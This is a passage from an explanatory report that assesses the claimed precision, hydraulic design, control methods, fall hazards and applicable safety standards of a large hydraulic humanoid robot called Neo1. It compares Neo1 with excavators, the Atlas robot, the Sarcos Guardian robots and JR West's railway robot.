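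A figure of 0.01 mm would be difficult even to check. The laser tracker's manufacturer specifies an error of up to 0.027 mm along each axis at a distance of 2 meters. Repeated readings of one point agree more closely, and Tobuschat and colleagues discarded those that varied by more than 0.006 mm. Such a tracker might therefore confirm repeatability of 0.01 mm but could not establish accuracy of 0.01 mm.

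### How testers measure repeatability

*A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) gives an example of the ISO 9283 test, run on a light two-armed robot named ARMADA. Its developers marked five points on a slanted plane inside an imaginary cube with 250 mm sides. The robot visited the points in order 30 times while twelve cameras recorded where its hand stopped.

For each point, the tester averages the recorded positions to find their center and then measures how far each one lies from it. *Telerobotic Operation of Intensive Care Unit Ventilators* (2020), which applies the test to a robot that taps touchscreens, gives the standard's formula:

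RP = l̄ + 3S

RP is the repeatability, l̄ is the average distance from the center, and S is the standard deviation of those distances, a measure of how much they vary. If a robot stops 0.004 mm from the center on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002 mm, its repeatability is 0.01 mm. Neo1's fingertip would usually have to stop much closer than 0.01 mm to the center to achieve this repeatability. The formula does not take accuracy into account.

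*Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2025) reviews criticism of the standard. The standard's statistics assume that robots don't drift over many repetitions, but real robots do. A robot may also be steadier in one direction than another, which a single figure doesn't show.

Weng and colleagues then tried an adapted version of the test on two robots. A UR10e, an industrial arm on a fixed base, had an average displacement of 0.017 mm, with nearly the same result in three trials. The average displacement of a Unitree G1, a small humanoid standing on its own legs, differed noticeably between three trials of 250 repetitions each. With an improved procedure, the researchers needed about 600 repetitions to determine the G1's average displacement to within 0.195 mm at 95% confidence.

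The researchers believe theirs was the first study of positioning repeatability in humanoids that use the whole body to reach. A standing robot has to keep its balance while its arm moves, and any sway in the legs or waist also moves the hand. Neo1 would have the same problem, with a much taller body, unless it rested on a rigid stand. If the company measured precision with the robot fixed in place, the figure would not apply when the robot stands free.

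### Precision figures for other machines

Heavy hydraulic machines work to much coarser tolerances. Hejrati (2024), in *Impact-Resilient Orchestrated Robust Controller for Heavy-duty Hydraulic Manipulators*, considers sub-centimeter accuracy critical for such machines to work autonomously. *Increasing the Task Flexibility of Heavy-Duty Manipulators Using Visual 6D Pose Estimation* (2025) reports an experiment in which a camera guided a heavy manipulator to line up two objects. After three or four corrections, the error in the camera's image was less than 2 mm.

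The robots in the table differ in size and in what the testers measured, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Machine | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Neo1 | 0.01 mm or finer | Maker's claim, test conditions unknown |
| UR10e industrial arm | 0.017 mm | Average displacement measured by Weng and colleagues |
| KUKA KR30-3, 30 kg payload | 0.06 mm | Maker's repeatability, quoted by Tobuschat and colleagues |
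| Tiangong 2.0 humanoid | ±0.2 mm | Maker's repeatability, which X-Humanoid lists under the hand |
| Heavy manipulator with a camera | Under 2 mm | Error in the camera's image after several corrections |
| ARMADA two-armed robot | 2.63 mm | Repeatability measured by its developers |

The KUKA is the most useful comparison. It has electric joints, a fixed base and a reach close to the one assumed for Neo1, and its maker specifies 0.06 mm. Tobuschat and colleagues note that makers' figures usually allow for difficult conditions, so the KUKA may do better in a calm laboratory. Even so, NeodraDynamics' figures are 6 to 60 times as fine, down to 0.001 mm, for a robot with more than 16 times the payload. Kawasaki observes that hydraulics has mainly been used in construction machinery, which needs power and toughness, while robots, which need speed and accuracy, have used electric motors. A hydraulic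 arm that beat a good electric one by that much would be a remarkable achievement, and the company would have good reason to publish the test.

### One actuator or the whole arm

The figure is much more plausible if it describes a single actuator. A good position sensor and valve might bring an unloaded piston back to within 0.01 mm. But with a lever arm of 9.3 cm and a reach of 2 meters, an error of that size at the shoulder's piston becomes about 0.2 mm at the fingertip, and the arm's other six joints would add their own errors. The 0.2 mm alone matches what X-Humanoid and 1X claim for their much smaller humanoids.

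Measurements of a robot arm for harvesting show the same pattern. In *Design and Control of a Novel Six-Degree-of-Freedom Hybrid Robotic Arm* (2024), two sliding axes, tested separately, had repeatabilities of 0.017 mm and 0.03 mm, but the end of the arm was less repeatable, at 0.109 mm. A company that wanted an impressive number could truthfully quote the figure for its best axis alone.

"Fingertip precision" might also mean the precision of a finger relative to the palm. Neo1's fingers would be about 18 cm long if they had human proportions. At that length, a fingertip error of 0.01 mm corresponds to an angle eleven times as large as at the end of a 2-meter arm, and a degree of warming lengthens the finger by only about 0.002 mm. With a light touch and steady conditions, 0.01 mm might be possible. That precision would help the robot adjust its grip, but it wouldn't let the robot place a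 heavy part to within 0.01 mm, because the palm would be less precise than the fingers.

A wheeled base, which the company is reportedly considering, would add another source of error. *A quantitative investigation for deployment of mobile collaborative robots in high-value manufacturing* (2024) examines a KUKA robot arm with a repeatability better than 0.1 mm, mounted on a driving platform. When turning, the platform was repeatable only to within 7 mm, or about 2.5 mm at lower speeds. The study suggests using the platform to bring the arm roughly into position and the arm to make the final adjustment. Even an arm that repeats programmed movements precisely would then need a camera or another sensor to find its target each time.

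### Heat, leaks and noise

The simplest way to control many hydraulic joints from one pump wastes a lot of energy. The pump keeps the supply line at full pressure. When a joint needs less pressure, its valve throttles the flow through a narrow opening, which turns the surplus energy into heat.

If the cylinder with the 40 mm piston moves 13 cm in one second, it uses about 0.16 liters of oil. Supplying that oil at 21 MPa takes about 3.4 kilowatts. If the arm is empty and needs only 5 MPa, about 0.8 kilowatts does useful work and the other 2.6 kilowatts heat the oil. With 20 liters in the circuit and no cooler, a joint that kept moving like this would warm the oil by nearly 5 °C a minute. Much of that heat would reach the arm, where each degree of warming lengthens 2 meters of steel by 0.024 mm.

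Engineers can avoid most of the throttling loss by giving each cylinder its own pump, as Kawasaki does in its Hydro Servo Muscle. That pump can also change how much oil it moves per turn, so the same small motor can drive the leg fast with little force or slowly with a lot. Neo1 would need 39 motors and 39 pumps instead of one of each, which would not fit the weight that NeodraDynamics gives for its actuators. "Digital hydraulics" could also reduce losses, depending on which of the term's several meanings NeodraDynamics intends.

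The more actuators a hydraulic robot has, the more places it can leak. Each of Neo1's 39 hydraulic actuators needs at least one seal around its moving piston or rotor and one wherever a rod or shaft leaves the housing, in addition to the seals at every hose connection. Kawasaki found that a blow along the rod could make its early design leak, and developed a special seal to prevent it. A robot that handles half-tonne loads would take such blows often. Hydraulics also has an advantage under impact, because a relief valve can divert oil within the circuit when something hits the arm, whereas the same shock can break the gears of an electric joint.

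Zhai and colleagues list large energy losses among the main problems of hydraulic walking robots, and they include quieter operation and less leakage among the aims of future work. They cite noise levels of 87 and 78 decibels from work on portable power units, comparable to a lawn mower and a vacuum cleaner. Neo1 would need far more power than a small walking robot if it had to lift quickly. That may be one reason the demonstration model runs on a cable, as early hydraulic humanoids did before their makers fitted the power supply on board.

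## From a scripted demonstration to independent work: control experiments and safety rules

The fixed program that Neo1 reportedly ran at the trade fairs would not be enough to control it in a mine or a damaged building. Experiments with excavators and smaller humanoids give a fair idea of how a large hydraulic robot could progress from a script to independent work, and of what could go wrong.

### Steps beyond a script

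Suppose Neo1 had to lift a 200 kg pump off its mounting. In teleoperation, a person would steer both arms throughout. With assisted control, the person would still steer, but software would keep the two hands level or stop them from pushing sideways against the bolts. With learned skills, the robot could carry out one step by itself, such as gripping the pump, once the person had selected it. Under supervised autonomy, the robot would also choose the order of the steps, while the person watched and intervened if something went wrong.

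Different parts of one robot can be at different steps. Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, tested a Unitree G1 humanoid on an active building site. A seated operator wore a headset that showed the robot's view and tracked the operator's hands, and the robot's arms and fingers copied the hand movements. The operator set the walking speed and direction with foot pedals, but a learned controller determined the leg movements.

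Two operators each did two tasks ten times. They always succeeded in carrying a hand tool about 4 meters to a bin, but took an average of 72 seconds, compared with 4 seconds without the robot. Painting a sheet of paper with a roller took 149 seconds instead of 47, and 4 of the 20 attempts failed, mostly because the robot had a poor grip on the roller. The operator who had used virtual reality before was faster at both tasks, so practice would probably narrow the gap. The motors also overheated in long sessions. The test was small, with only two people handling light tools, but the grip failures matter for Neo1 because dropping a pump, unlike a paint roller, could cause harm.

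Hydraulics can make teleoperation harder still. *Reinforcement Learning-based Virtual Fixtures for Teleoperation of Hydraulic Construction Machine* (2023) reports a delay of 550 milliseconds between command and response on one such machine. A hand moving at half a meter per second travels about 27 cm in that time, so an operator who reacts to what the camera shows will overshoot. Virtual fixtures are a form of assisted control in which software keeps a tool on a line or surface, much as a ruler guides a pencil.

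Two-armed work is a strong case for sharing control between a person and software. According to *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), autonomous control of two arms is not yet robust enough by itself, while pure teleoperation puts a heavy mental and physical load on the operator. The paper's system divides the work by skill between the operator and the software. In tests, a real two-armed robot used it to drill holes, place brackets and fasten screws for building façades.

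### Why hydraulic joints are hard to control

When a controller sends more current to an electric motor, the torque rises within milliseconds. In a hydraulic joint, a valve has to open and oil has to build up pressure before the piston moves. Canales, Nan and colleagues (2026), who trained a controller for a large excavator, name three difficulties besides this delay in *Precision at Speed*: small commands have no effect, the response changes with the load, and the joints affect one another.

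Manufacturers build excavator valves for human operators and, for safety, deliberately leave a wide dead band around the closed position, where commands have no effect. The engineers who automated HEAP, a 12-ton walking excavator at ETH Zurich, used a table of 13 pairs of valve settings and piston speeds to let the computer jump straight across the dead band (Jud, Kerscher and colleagues, *HEAP*, 2021). They also fitted servo valves, but dirt in the oil interfered with the first type they used in the legs, so they replaced it with one that had a stronger motor. A robot that works in mines would need very clean oil or equally sturdy valves.

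The effect of the load follows from the way oil flows through a narrow opening. With the valve in one position, the speed of the piston is roughly proportional to the square root of the pressure left over after the load has taken its share:

v ∝ √(p_s − p_L)

Here p_s is the supply pressure and p_L is the pressure the load requires. If the supply pressure is 21 MPa, an empty arm that needs 5 MPa leaves 16 MPa to drive the flow, and a loaded arm that needs 18 MPa leaves 3 MPa. For the same command, the loaded arm then moves at about 43% of the empty arm's speed (√3 / √16 ≈ 0.43). Neo1's arms would slow down like this whenever the robot picked up something heavy.

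Joints that share a pump also share a limited flow of oil. A piston 40 mm across moving at 13 cm per second uses nearly 10 liters a minute. A pump that delivers 20 liters a minute can supply two such joints at that speed, but when a third starts, at least one must slow down. More of the oil goes to the joint with the lightest load, because it offers the least resistance. The elbow's response to a command therefore depends on what the shoulder and the other arm are doing.

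HEAP has two kinds of supply for its arm. One is a pump that raises its pressure only when a joint needs it, which saves energy. The other keeps oil at full pressure in an accumulator, so the servo valves can draw on it without delay, but this wastes more energy. NeodraDynamics faces the same choice, and the faster response uses extra energy that a robot without a cable would have to carry.

### Training in simulation

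Engineers can write equations for these effects, but the numbers in them differ between machines. Many now record how the real machine responds to commands and train a neural network to predict the response. They add this network, called an actuator model, to a simulation of the machine's body, then train a policy there. The policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into commands.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The policy issues commands, receives a numerical score for the result, and is adjusted to raise that score. Its first attempts are close to random, which is harmless in a simulation but could wreck a real machine.

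Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (*Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, 2026) used the method to make a 5-tonne John Deere loader balance on its two front wheels, a stunt that few human drivers can do. They measured the loader's dimensions with a tape measure and its weight distribution with truck scales. Then they drove it back and forth for an hour and a half and used the data to train a network to predict the wheel speed 0.02 seconds ahead from the previous 1.8 seconds of commands and speeds. Another 20 minutes of data, recorded while the loader balanced, improved the result slightly.

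No simulation matches the machine exactly, so the researchers varied the simulation. In each practice run they changed the position of the arm, the center of mass and the resistance to rotation, added errors to the sensor readings, and pushed the simulated loader at random. A policy that works in all these versions has a good chance of working on the real loader. Policies trained without sensor errors were unreliable on it.

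With the arm at 28° or 31°, the real loader swung up and balanced in all 23 trials. At 34°, higher than in any of the practice runs, the bucket hit the ground in 3 of 14 trials. Extra wheels on the bucket and a bar at the back protected the machine from damage. The loader also drove on two wheels over bumps 75 cm high, although the policy had practiced only on flat ground. Only the trials on the real machine showed that the policy could handle the bumps but not reliably the higher arm angle.

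When the researchers jacked up the loader so that its wheels turned freely, the wheels responded to commands almost exactly as they did on the ground, so the actuator model could leave out the load. A model of Neo1's arms would have to include the load, since each arm is supposed to handle anything from an empty hand to 250 kg.

Researchers have also used the method on arms. In *Task Space Control of Hydraulic Construction Machines using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a policy trained only in simulation controlled the arm of a Brokk 170, a remote-controlled demolition machine. To check the simulation, the researchers sent the same 30 seconds of commands to the real and simulated arms, and the accumulated difference between the two was fairly small.

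### What excavators have learned to do

ETH Zurich has the longest published record with large hydraulic arms. Its HEAP machine began as an ordinary Menzi Muck excavator with four wheeled legs. By 2021, HEAP's self-balancing legs had worked for hundreds of hours and coped with deep mud and slopes of up to 45°. *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning* (2023) reports that researchers have since used the machine for forestry, digging and building rock walls.

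Canales and colleagues compare their controller with three earlier ones from the same laboratory. All four guided an excavator's arm through the air along a set path. The error in the table is the average distance between the end of the arm and where it should have been at each moment.

| Controller | Training time on the machine | Average speed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egli and Hutter, 2022 | 100 minutes | 20 cm/s | 2.8 cm |
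| Nan and Hutter, 2024 | 10 minutes, after simulation | 37.5 cm/s | 8.6 cm |
| Nan and colleagues, 2026 | 150 minutes | 52 cm/s | 4.5 cm |
| Canales and colleagues, 2026 | 20 minutes | 28 cm/s | 2.7 cm |
| Canales and colleagues, 2026 | 60 minutes | 27 cm/s | 2.0 cm |

The 2026 controller by Canales and colleagues learned directly on the machine, an 11.5-ton excavator, without a simulation. For the first two minutes, the computer moved four joints of the arm in random waves and recorded the results. Five neural networks learned from these recordings to predict the arm's movement. The computer then used the networks to plan every movement. It compared thousands of possible command sequences for the next 1.2 seconds, carried out the first step of the resulting plan, and planned again 40 milliseconds later. After every ten movements, the networks trained on the new data. To limit the damage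 from early mistakes, the researchers first capped the commands at half strength, then raised the cap step by step.

The arm did better when it had to match only the shape of the path, not the timing. After an hour of training, it followed long paths at 75 cm per second with an average deviation of 0.69 cm and a maximum of 4 cm. That is excellent for a machine of this size, but the average is still 690 times the 0.01 mm that Edwards relays for Neo1. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since an arm can be more precise at rest than when following a path, and Neo1 is much lighter.

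The test was limited to one training run for each of three ways of scoring the movement, and the arm never touched anything. The researchers leave soil contact, changing loads and collision avoidance to future work, but Neo1's intended jobs involve all three.

Digging involves contact, but a bucket can be several centimeters off and still come up full. In 2021, researchers from Baidu, the Chinese internet company, and their colleagues described in *Science Robotics* an excavator that loaded material by itself. *From Target Selection to Digging* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the job between two kinds of policy. One was trained by reinforcement learning to move the bucket to and from the pile. The other learned to dig from demonstrations by skilled operators, a method called imitation learning. A laser scanner mapped the pile after each scoop so that the software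 could choose the next place to dig. The system completed three runs of five scoops each on a scaled-down hydraulic excavator. Fifteen scoops show that the parts work together but are too few to estimate how often they would fail in a day's work.

### Humanoids with loads

Humanoids trained to carry things handle far less than Neo1 is supposed to. In *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Unitree G1 walked with a 4 kg object, about 11% of the robot's weight of roughly 35 kg. Neo1's claimed payload is 42% of its weight. The G1 also pushed and pulled a cart with a total load of 112.8 kg, but the wheels carried that weight, and the robot only had to overcome their resistance.

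Researchers have moved to heavier loads in steps. *HULK* (2026) describes a trained humanoid controller that could walk with 10 kg in each hand in simulation. The controller was given a prediction of how the load would shift the robot's balance, so it didn't have to learn this from falls. In *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks*, Fu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had the controller estimate the disturbance from the robot's recent movements. They trained it entirely in simulation and ran it on a full-size humanoid without further adjustment.

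Both ideas should work on a larger robot, because the physics of balance is the same. But errors in estimating a load's weight matter more at that scale, since a 10% error is 0.4 kg on a 4 kg box and 50 kg on a 500 kg load.

### What carries over to Neo1 and what data is missing

NeodraDynamics could use the excavator methods for the joints with little change. The virtual-fixtures researchers recorded one hour of data per joint, which would mean 39 hours, about a working week, for Neo1's 39 hydraulic joints. Recording each joint separately would miss how the joints affect one another's oil supply, and there are 741 possible pairs to cover. Canales and colleagues got good results from only 40 minutes of data with four joints moving together, so recording many joints at once should keep the task manageable. The company would have to repeat some of the recordings as seals wear and the oil ages.

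Holding one object with two arms adds a difficulty that an excavator doesn't have. If the hands are a centimeter too far apart, the arms pull on the object as well as lifting it. A controller that corrects only the position of each hand will then raise the pressure until the hands reach their targets or something bends or breaks. Cylinders that push with tonnes of force can bend a steel part, so the controller needs to limit force as well as correct position. Pressure sensors in the cylinders can measure the force roughly, as they do on HEAP.

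The hardest data to get would be about the tasks themselves, such as how to grip a pump, how to tell when a bolt is about to jam, and what to do if a load begins to slip. Logs from excavator operators cover heavy loads but not handling with fingers, and recordings from small humanoids show fingers handling only light objects. *KUKAloha* (2026), which presents a teleoperation system for construction arms, names the quality, quantity and variety of demonstrations as the basic limits on imitation learning.

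Teleoperation can supply demonstrations while the robot does useful work. Ali Pour and colleagues recorded the camera images, touch readings and motor commands from every session for this purpose. At the speed and success rate of the painting trials, NeodraDynamics would need 1,250 attempts and about 52 hours of robot time to collect a thousand successful demonstrations of a single task. That is manageable for one task and one object, but the time required grows quickly with every new object, every new site and every load heavy enough to require a crew and a cleared floor, especially if the company has only one prototype to record with.

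Supervised autonomy is therefore much closer for a narrow, repeated job, such as moving one type of casting between two fixed stands, than for disaster work, where every load is different. A large dataset from other robots might speed progress, but nobody has yet shown that skills learned with small electric hands transfer to large hydraulic ones.

### The energy of a fall

A robot that weighs 1,200 kg and whose center of mass drops 2 meters releases this much energy:

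E = m × g × h = 1,200 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 2 m ≈ 23,500 J

A car of the same weight has that much energy at about 22 km/h. A two-meter drop is a slightly high estimate for a robot 4 meters tall, because its center of mass comes to rest above the floor. If it stops 40 cm above the floor, the energy is about 18,800 J. A 500 kg load that falls 1.5 meters with the robot adds about 7,400 J.

A uniform 4-meter pole that topples from a lean of 5 degrees takes about 1.9 seconds to fall, and its tip, the fastest part, hits the ground at about 39 km/h. Neo1 is not a uniform pole, but these numbers should be roughly right for a stiff robot. A person next to it would have less than two seconds to notice the fall, judge its direction and get out of a danger zone 4 meters long.

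### Why an emergency stop can cause a fall

When someone presses the emergency stop on an ordinary factory arm, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is, bolted to the floor. A balancing robot stays upright only because its controller keeps making small corrections, so cutting the power can make it fall.

Closing the valves on a hydraulic humanoid would stiffen its joints and freeze its pose. If both feet were on the ground and its center of mass was between them, the robot would probably stay standing. In the middle of a step, it would fall stiffly from its full height instead of crumpling.

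When Lorentz and colleagues stopped sending commands to a loader balancing on two wheels, for example, it dropped back onto four with a severe impact, and the front wheels bounced off the ground. They trained a separate policy to land it safely, which took more power than balancing. The loader drove forward at full speed to bring the rear wheels down quickly, then switched to full speed backward within about a second and a half to soften the impact.

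A walking Neo1 would need a similar routine: put both feet down, lower the load, crouch, and only then switch off. The controller, the sensors and a source of pressure, which could be an accumulator, would have to keep working for several seconds after the stop signal. One liter of oil leaving the accumulator at a constant 21 MPa can do 21,000 joules of work, although in practice the pressure falls as the accumulator empties. This reserve is also a hazard because the arms can still move after the pump has stopped, so a technician has to drain the accumulator before reaching inside.

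### What holds the load when the pressure fails

When an arm's valve closes, trapped oil holds the arm up. If the hose between the valve and the cylinder bursts, that oil escapes and the arm drops. Builders of cranes and lifting platforms prevent this by mounting a load-holding valve directly on the cylinder. Oil can enter the cylinder freely but can leave only while pressure from the control side keeps the load-holding valve open. If a hose bursts or the pump stops, this valve shuts and the load stays up.

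Neo1 would need load-holding valves at the shoulders and elbows at least, and also in the fingers, where a loss of pressure would loosen the grip. A 500 kg load that falls 2 meters releases 9,800 joules. The two electric joints in the forearms need brakes instead, since an off-center load would twist the forearm as soon as the current stopped. Each valve adds weight to an actuator that supposedly weighs only about 1 kg. Nobody has reported whether Neo1 has load-holding valves or brakes.

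### What wheels would change

NeodraDynamics is reportedly considering a wide wheeled base, which would keep the robot upright without power. An emergency stop could then work much as it does on a factory arm, and the robot's arms could either set the load down under control or hold it.

The base could still tip if it braked too hard. Assume that the robot's center of mass is 2 meters above the floor and 0.75 meters behind the front wheels, and that the robot holds 500 kg at the same height, 1 meter ahead of its center of mass. The combined center of mass is then about 0.46 meters behind the front wheels, and the rear wheels lift off at this deceleration:

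a = 9.81 m/s² × 0.46 m / 2 m ≈ 2.2 m/s²

A car can brake more than three times as hard as the base can. From a walking pace of 1.5 meters per second, the base would need at least half a meter to stop, and more on a downward slope. Keeping the load low and close to the body would help a lot.

Wheels also limit where the robot can go. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (2026) reports that wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points in electrical substations. This limit would hardly matter in a port or an assembly hall with a flat floor.

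### International safety standards

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition in February 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*, it thoroughly revises the 2011 edition, and Europe has adopted both of its parts. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer and treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because the safety of an arm can't be fully judged without its tool, task and workplace. Part 2 covers the finished application, including the cell in which the robot works. A Neo1 that met every requirement of Part 1 would therefore still need a separate safety assessment at each site.

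Part 1 doesn't apply to underwater robots or to places open to the public. It suits a factory version of Neo1 with a fixed or wheeled base much better than one on legs. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather's presentation for the standards organization ASTM, lists dynamic stability (the ability to stay upright through constant movement) among the risks that existing standards don't address.

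ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, published by Novanta, which takes part in the work, dates the start to July 2025 and gives a three-year schedule, which would end in mid-2028. By mid-2026, the standard was a committee draft, an early version that national experts review. ISO defines its scope as industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Legged robots and self-balancing wheeled robots fit this definition, but a Neo1 on a wide, stable base would not. A second part is planned on putting such robots to work at a particular site.

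The draft leaves out most of the places for which NeodraDynamics promotes Neo1. It excludes underwater robots and doesn't cover the hazards of underground use, explosive atmospheres, nuclear environments or ionizing radiation. DIN's entry for the European version, *prEN ISO 25785-1*, lists the same exclusions. Work on that version began in January 2026. The draft still covers assembly work and cargo handling at sites that keep the public out. A mine or nuclear plant would need other rules in addition to this standard to deal with the extra hazards, but the exclusions don't ban robots from those sites.

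The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under a person's control. It would therefore not cover a Neo1 driven by remote control, even if the robot kept its own balance. This exclusion is awkward because a remotely driven robot falls just as hard as an autonomous one, and teleoperation is the most likely first step for a robot like this.

ISO is further along with ISO 18646-5, a standard for testing how well legged robots walk, which entered its final stage in May 2026. It mainly contains performance tests for service robots, and ISO states that it is not intended for checking safety. A good result would show that a robot can walk, but not what happens to the people around it when it falls.

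### China's standards for humanoids

China's rules are at an earlier stage, though the government wants to move quickly. In August 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released a draft plan to set at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, as Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports. The plan includes test methods and a system for grading what a robot can do, and an independent grade would be valuable for Neo1.

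The draft defines humanoid robots as AI-driven machines that have a human-like form and can perform complex tasks autonomously. A robot that only runs a fixed program doesn't meet this definition, even if it looks human. If the final version keeps this wording, it may be unclear which of the new standards apply to a scripted or remotely driven Neo1.

China is also planning mandatory safety rules. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice dated December 2, opens nine proposed projects for mandatory national standards to public comment from December 3 to 9. The projects include standards for the electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design of humanoids, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The comments concern whether to start the projects, so binding requirements are still some way off.

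The mechanical safety project matters most for a 1.2-tonne robot, but the published summaries don't specify whether it will cover falls, stored hydraulic pressure or suspended loads. The ethics proposal is mainly about robots in homes and care facilities. It would require them to protect private data and forbid them to encourage emotional dependence, which is hardly a concern with a machine for mines and ports. It would also require every robot to carry a unique, unalterable code, which could help investigators trace a machine after an accident at a mine or port.

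## What happened to earlier giant and hydraulic robots

Among the robots that most resemble Neo1, only one design appears to have entered regular commercial use. West Japan Railway (JR West) has used it since July 2024 to paint equipment and cut trees along its lines. That robot holds 40 kg, less than a tenth of the payload NeodraDynamics claims for Neo1. It has no legs, and a person controls its arms. The others stayed in research, lost their maker's support or served mainly as entertainment.

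### Hydraulic Atlas and its electric successor

Boston Dynamics introduced its hydraulic humanoid Atlas in 2013 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and retired it on April 16, 2024, without ever turning it into a commercial product. Chen's *Boston Dynamics retires decade-old hydraulic Atlas, unveils next-gen commercial electric model* describes the old robot as oriented toward search and rescue, similar to the disaster work proposed for Neo1. Several teams used Atlas robots in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest in disaster tasks. The last version was about 1.5 meters tall, weighed about 89 kg and became famous for videos of its running and backflips. It could also lift and maneuver heavy, irregular objects, according to Drives & Controls' *Hydraulic humanoid retires and electric successor is revealed*.

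Boston Dynamics unveiled an all-electric Atlas the same week. Łysoń attributed the switch to easier maintenance and finer control. In its announcement, the company emphasized that the new robot would be stronger, more dexterous and more agile, and would not be limited to a human range of motion. Unlike a hydraulic cylinder, an electric motor can turn continuously.

The claim of greater strength is a problem for NeodraDynamics, because strength is the usual reason to put up with hydraulics. The company that made the claim was promoting a new product, but it had worked with hydraulic humanoids for over a decade. At human size, hydraulics probably no longer offers enough extra force to justify the pumps and hoses. Neo1 weighs more than 13 times as much as the last hydraulic Atlas and its joints need far more torque, so Atlas doesn't show whether hydraulics is worthwhile for a robot of that size.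 Electric factory arms can lift 500 kg too, but they typically weigh over two tonnes and are bolted to the floor.

The electric Atlas has not yet proven commercially viable either. Built In's *Boston Dynamics Introduces Electric Humanoid Atlas Robot* (2024) reported a plan to test it with customers over the next few years, starting with the carmaker Hyundai. In October 2026 Łysoń said the robots were already being tested in Hyundai's factories, but he thought Atlas's profitability was as uncertain as Neo1's. Hyundai also controls Boston Dynamics, so a trial in its factories is weaker evidence of demand than an order from an unrelated company would be.

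### The Sarcos Guardian robots

The Guardian GT, from the American company Sarcos, comes closest to Neo1 in strength. It had one or two arms on a tracked or wheeled base. According to Robotic Gizmos' *Guardian GT*, each arm was 7 feet (2.1 meters) long with seven degrees of freedom, and the robot had a maximum payload of 1,000 pounds (454 kg). Neo1's arms also have seven axes each, and their claimed payload is only 10% higher.

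IBTimes UK's *Watch this robot with 7ft long arms lift over 500lbs with ease* gives a much lower figure, a little over 220 kg. The two figures would agree if the lower one is for one arm and the higher one is for two. Neo1's figure of 500 kg "for both arms together" is similarly ambiguous.

An operator steered the GT through a headset that showed the view from the robot's cameras. The distances between its shoulder, elbow and wrist had the same proportions as a person's, so when the operator bent an elbow, the robot's hand ended up where the operator expected. Sarcos' chief executive, Ben Wolff, said this let a complete beginner use the machine without training. That may well be true of getting it to move, but working quickly probably takes practice, as the trials with a small humanoid on a building site suggested.

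Sarcos' next two-armed robot, the Guardian XT, had a fifth of the GT's maximum payload. It could lift 100 pounds (45 kg) per arm, and its two-armed version weighed less than 250 pounds (113 kg), according to New Equipment Digest's *Guardian XT Mobile Robot*. Sarcos intended customers to mount it on a lift or vehicle and use it with ordinary hand-held power tools, and expected to start selling it by the end of 2022.

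Many boom lifts, the machines that raise workers in a basket, can carry around 227 kg, enough for the XT and its full load, which together weigh about 204 kg. A customer could put the XT on a lift it already owned or rented, an advantage Sarcos may have had in mind. The GT's payload alone would have been twice what such a lift can carry, and a 1.2-tonne robot would need a crane or a specially built vehicle to work at height.

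Sarcos had a US Navy contract to expand testing of the DX, a one-armed relative of the XT (Robotics 24/7, *Sarcos Completes Beta Development of Guardian XT Teleoperated Robotic Avatar*). It also bought the Pittsburgh robot maker RE2 for $100 million (Robotics 24/7, *Sarcos Technology and Robotics Corp. Hones Robots, Exoskeletons*) and added RE2's underwater arm to its range.

A Sarcos brochure (2023) for a pair of underwater arms gives the details a buyer needs to judge whether they suit a job at 200 meters, which are missing for Neo1. Each arm lifts 7.5 kg underwater. The standard version works down to 300 meters and a deeper version to 1,000 meters or more. Oil fills the arms at slightly higher pressure than the surrounding water, so any leak pushes oil out instead of letting water in. The arms fit small underwater vehicles, which explains some of the gap between 7.5 kg and the 250 kg per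 arm claimed for Neo1.

Sarcos left the hardware business for AI software for robots and renamed itself Palladyne AI. iFixit lists Sarcos's powered suit for workers, the Guardian XO, as discontinued in 2024, with a rental price of $100,000 a year. That doesn't explain what happened to the GT and the XT, which were different products. No account has turned up of either robot doing steady paid work.

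### A two-armed robot for disaster sites

A Japanese government research program tried to make construction machinery capable of more delicate work. Excavators are tough enough for disaster sites, but the country's Cabinet Office notes that they are bad at removing unstable rubble without bringing it down, or at opening the door of a crushed car. The program's engineers built a heavy two-armed robot that could sense force and touch. A drone powered through a cable helped show the operator the surroundings from above.

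In a test in Fukushima in November 2018, the robot braced itself with one arm on unstable footing while it searched a collapsed house with the other. Neo1 could brace itself the same way to handle loads beyond its tipping limit, but it would have only one arm free for the load. The Cabinet Office considers the robot's effectiveness demonstrated, but the trials took place at mock disaster sites where the organizers had arranged the damage.

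### The railway robot of JR West and Jinki Ittai

JR West's machine is a humanoid upper body on the end of a boom. The boom is mounted on a truck that can drive on roads and rails, and the operator sits in a cockpit on the truck. Its first jobs were painting the structures that hold up overhead wires and cutting trees that grow too close to the line. Both jobs normally require people to work high up near live wires, where they can fall or get an electric shock.

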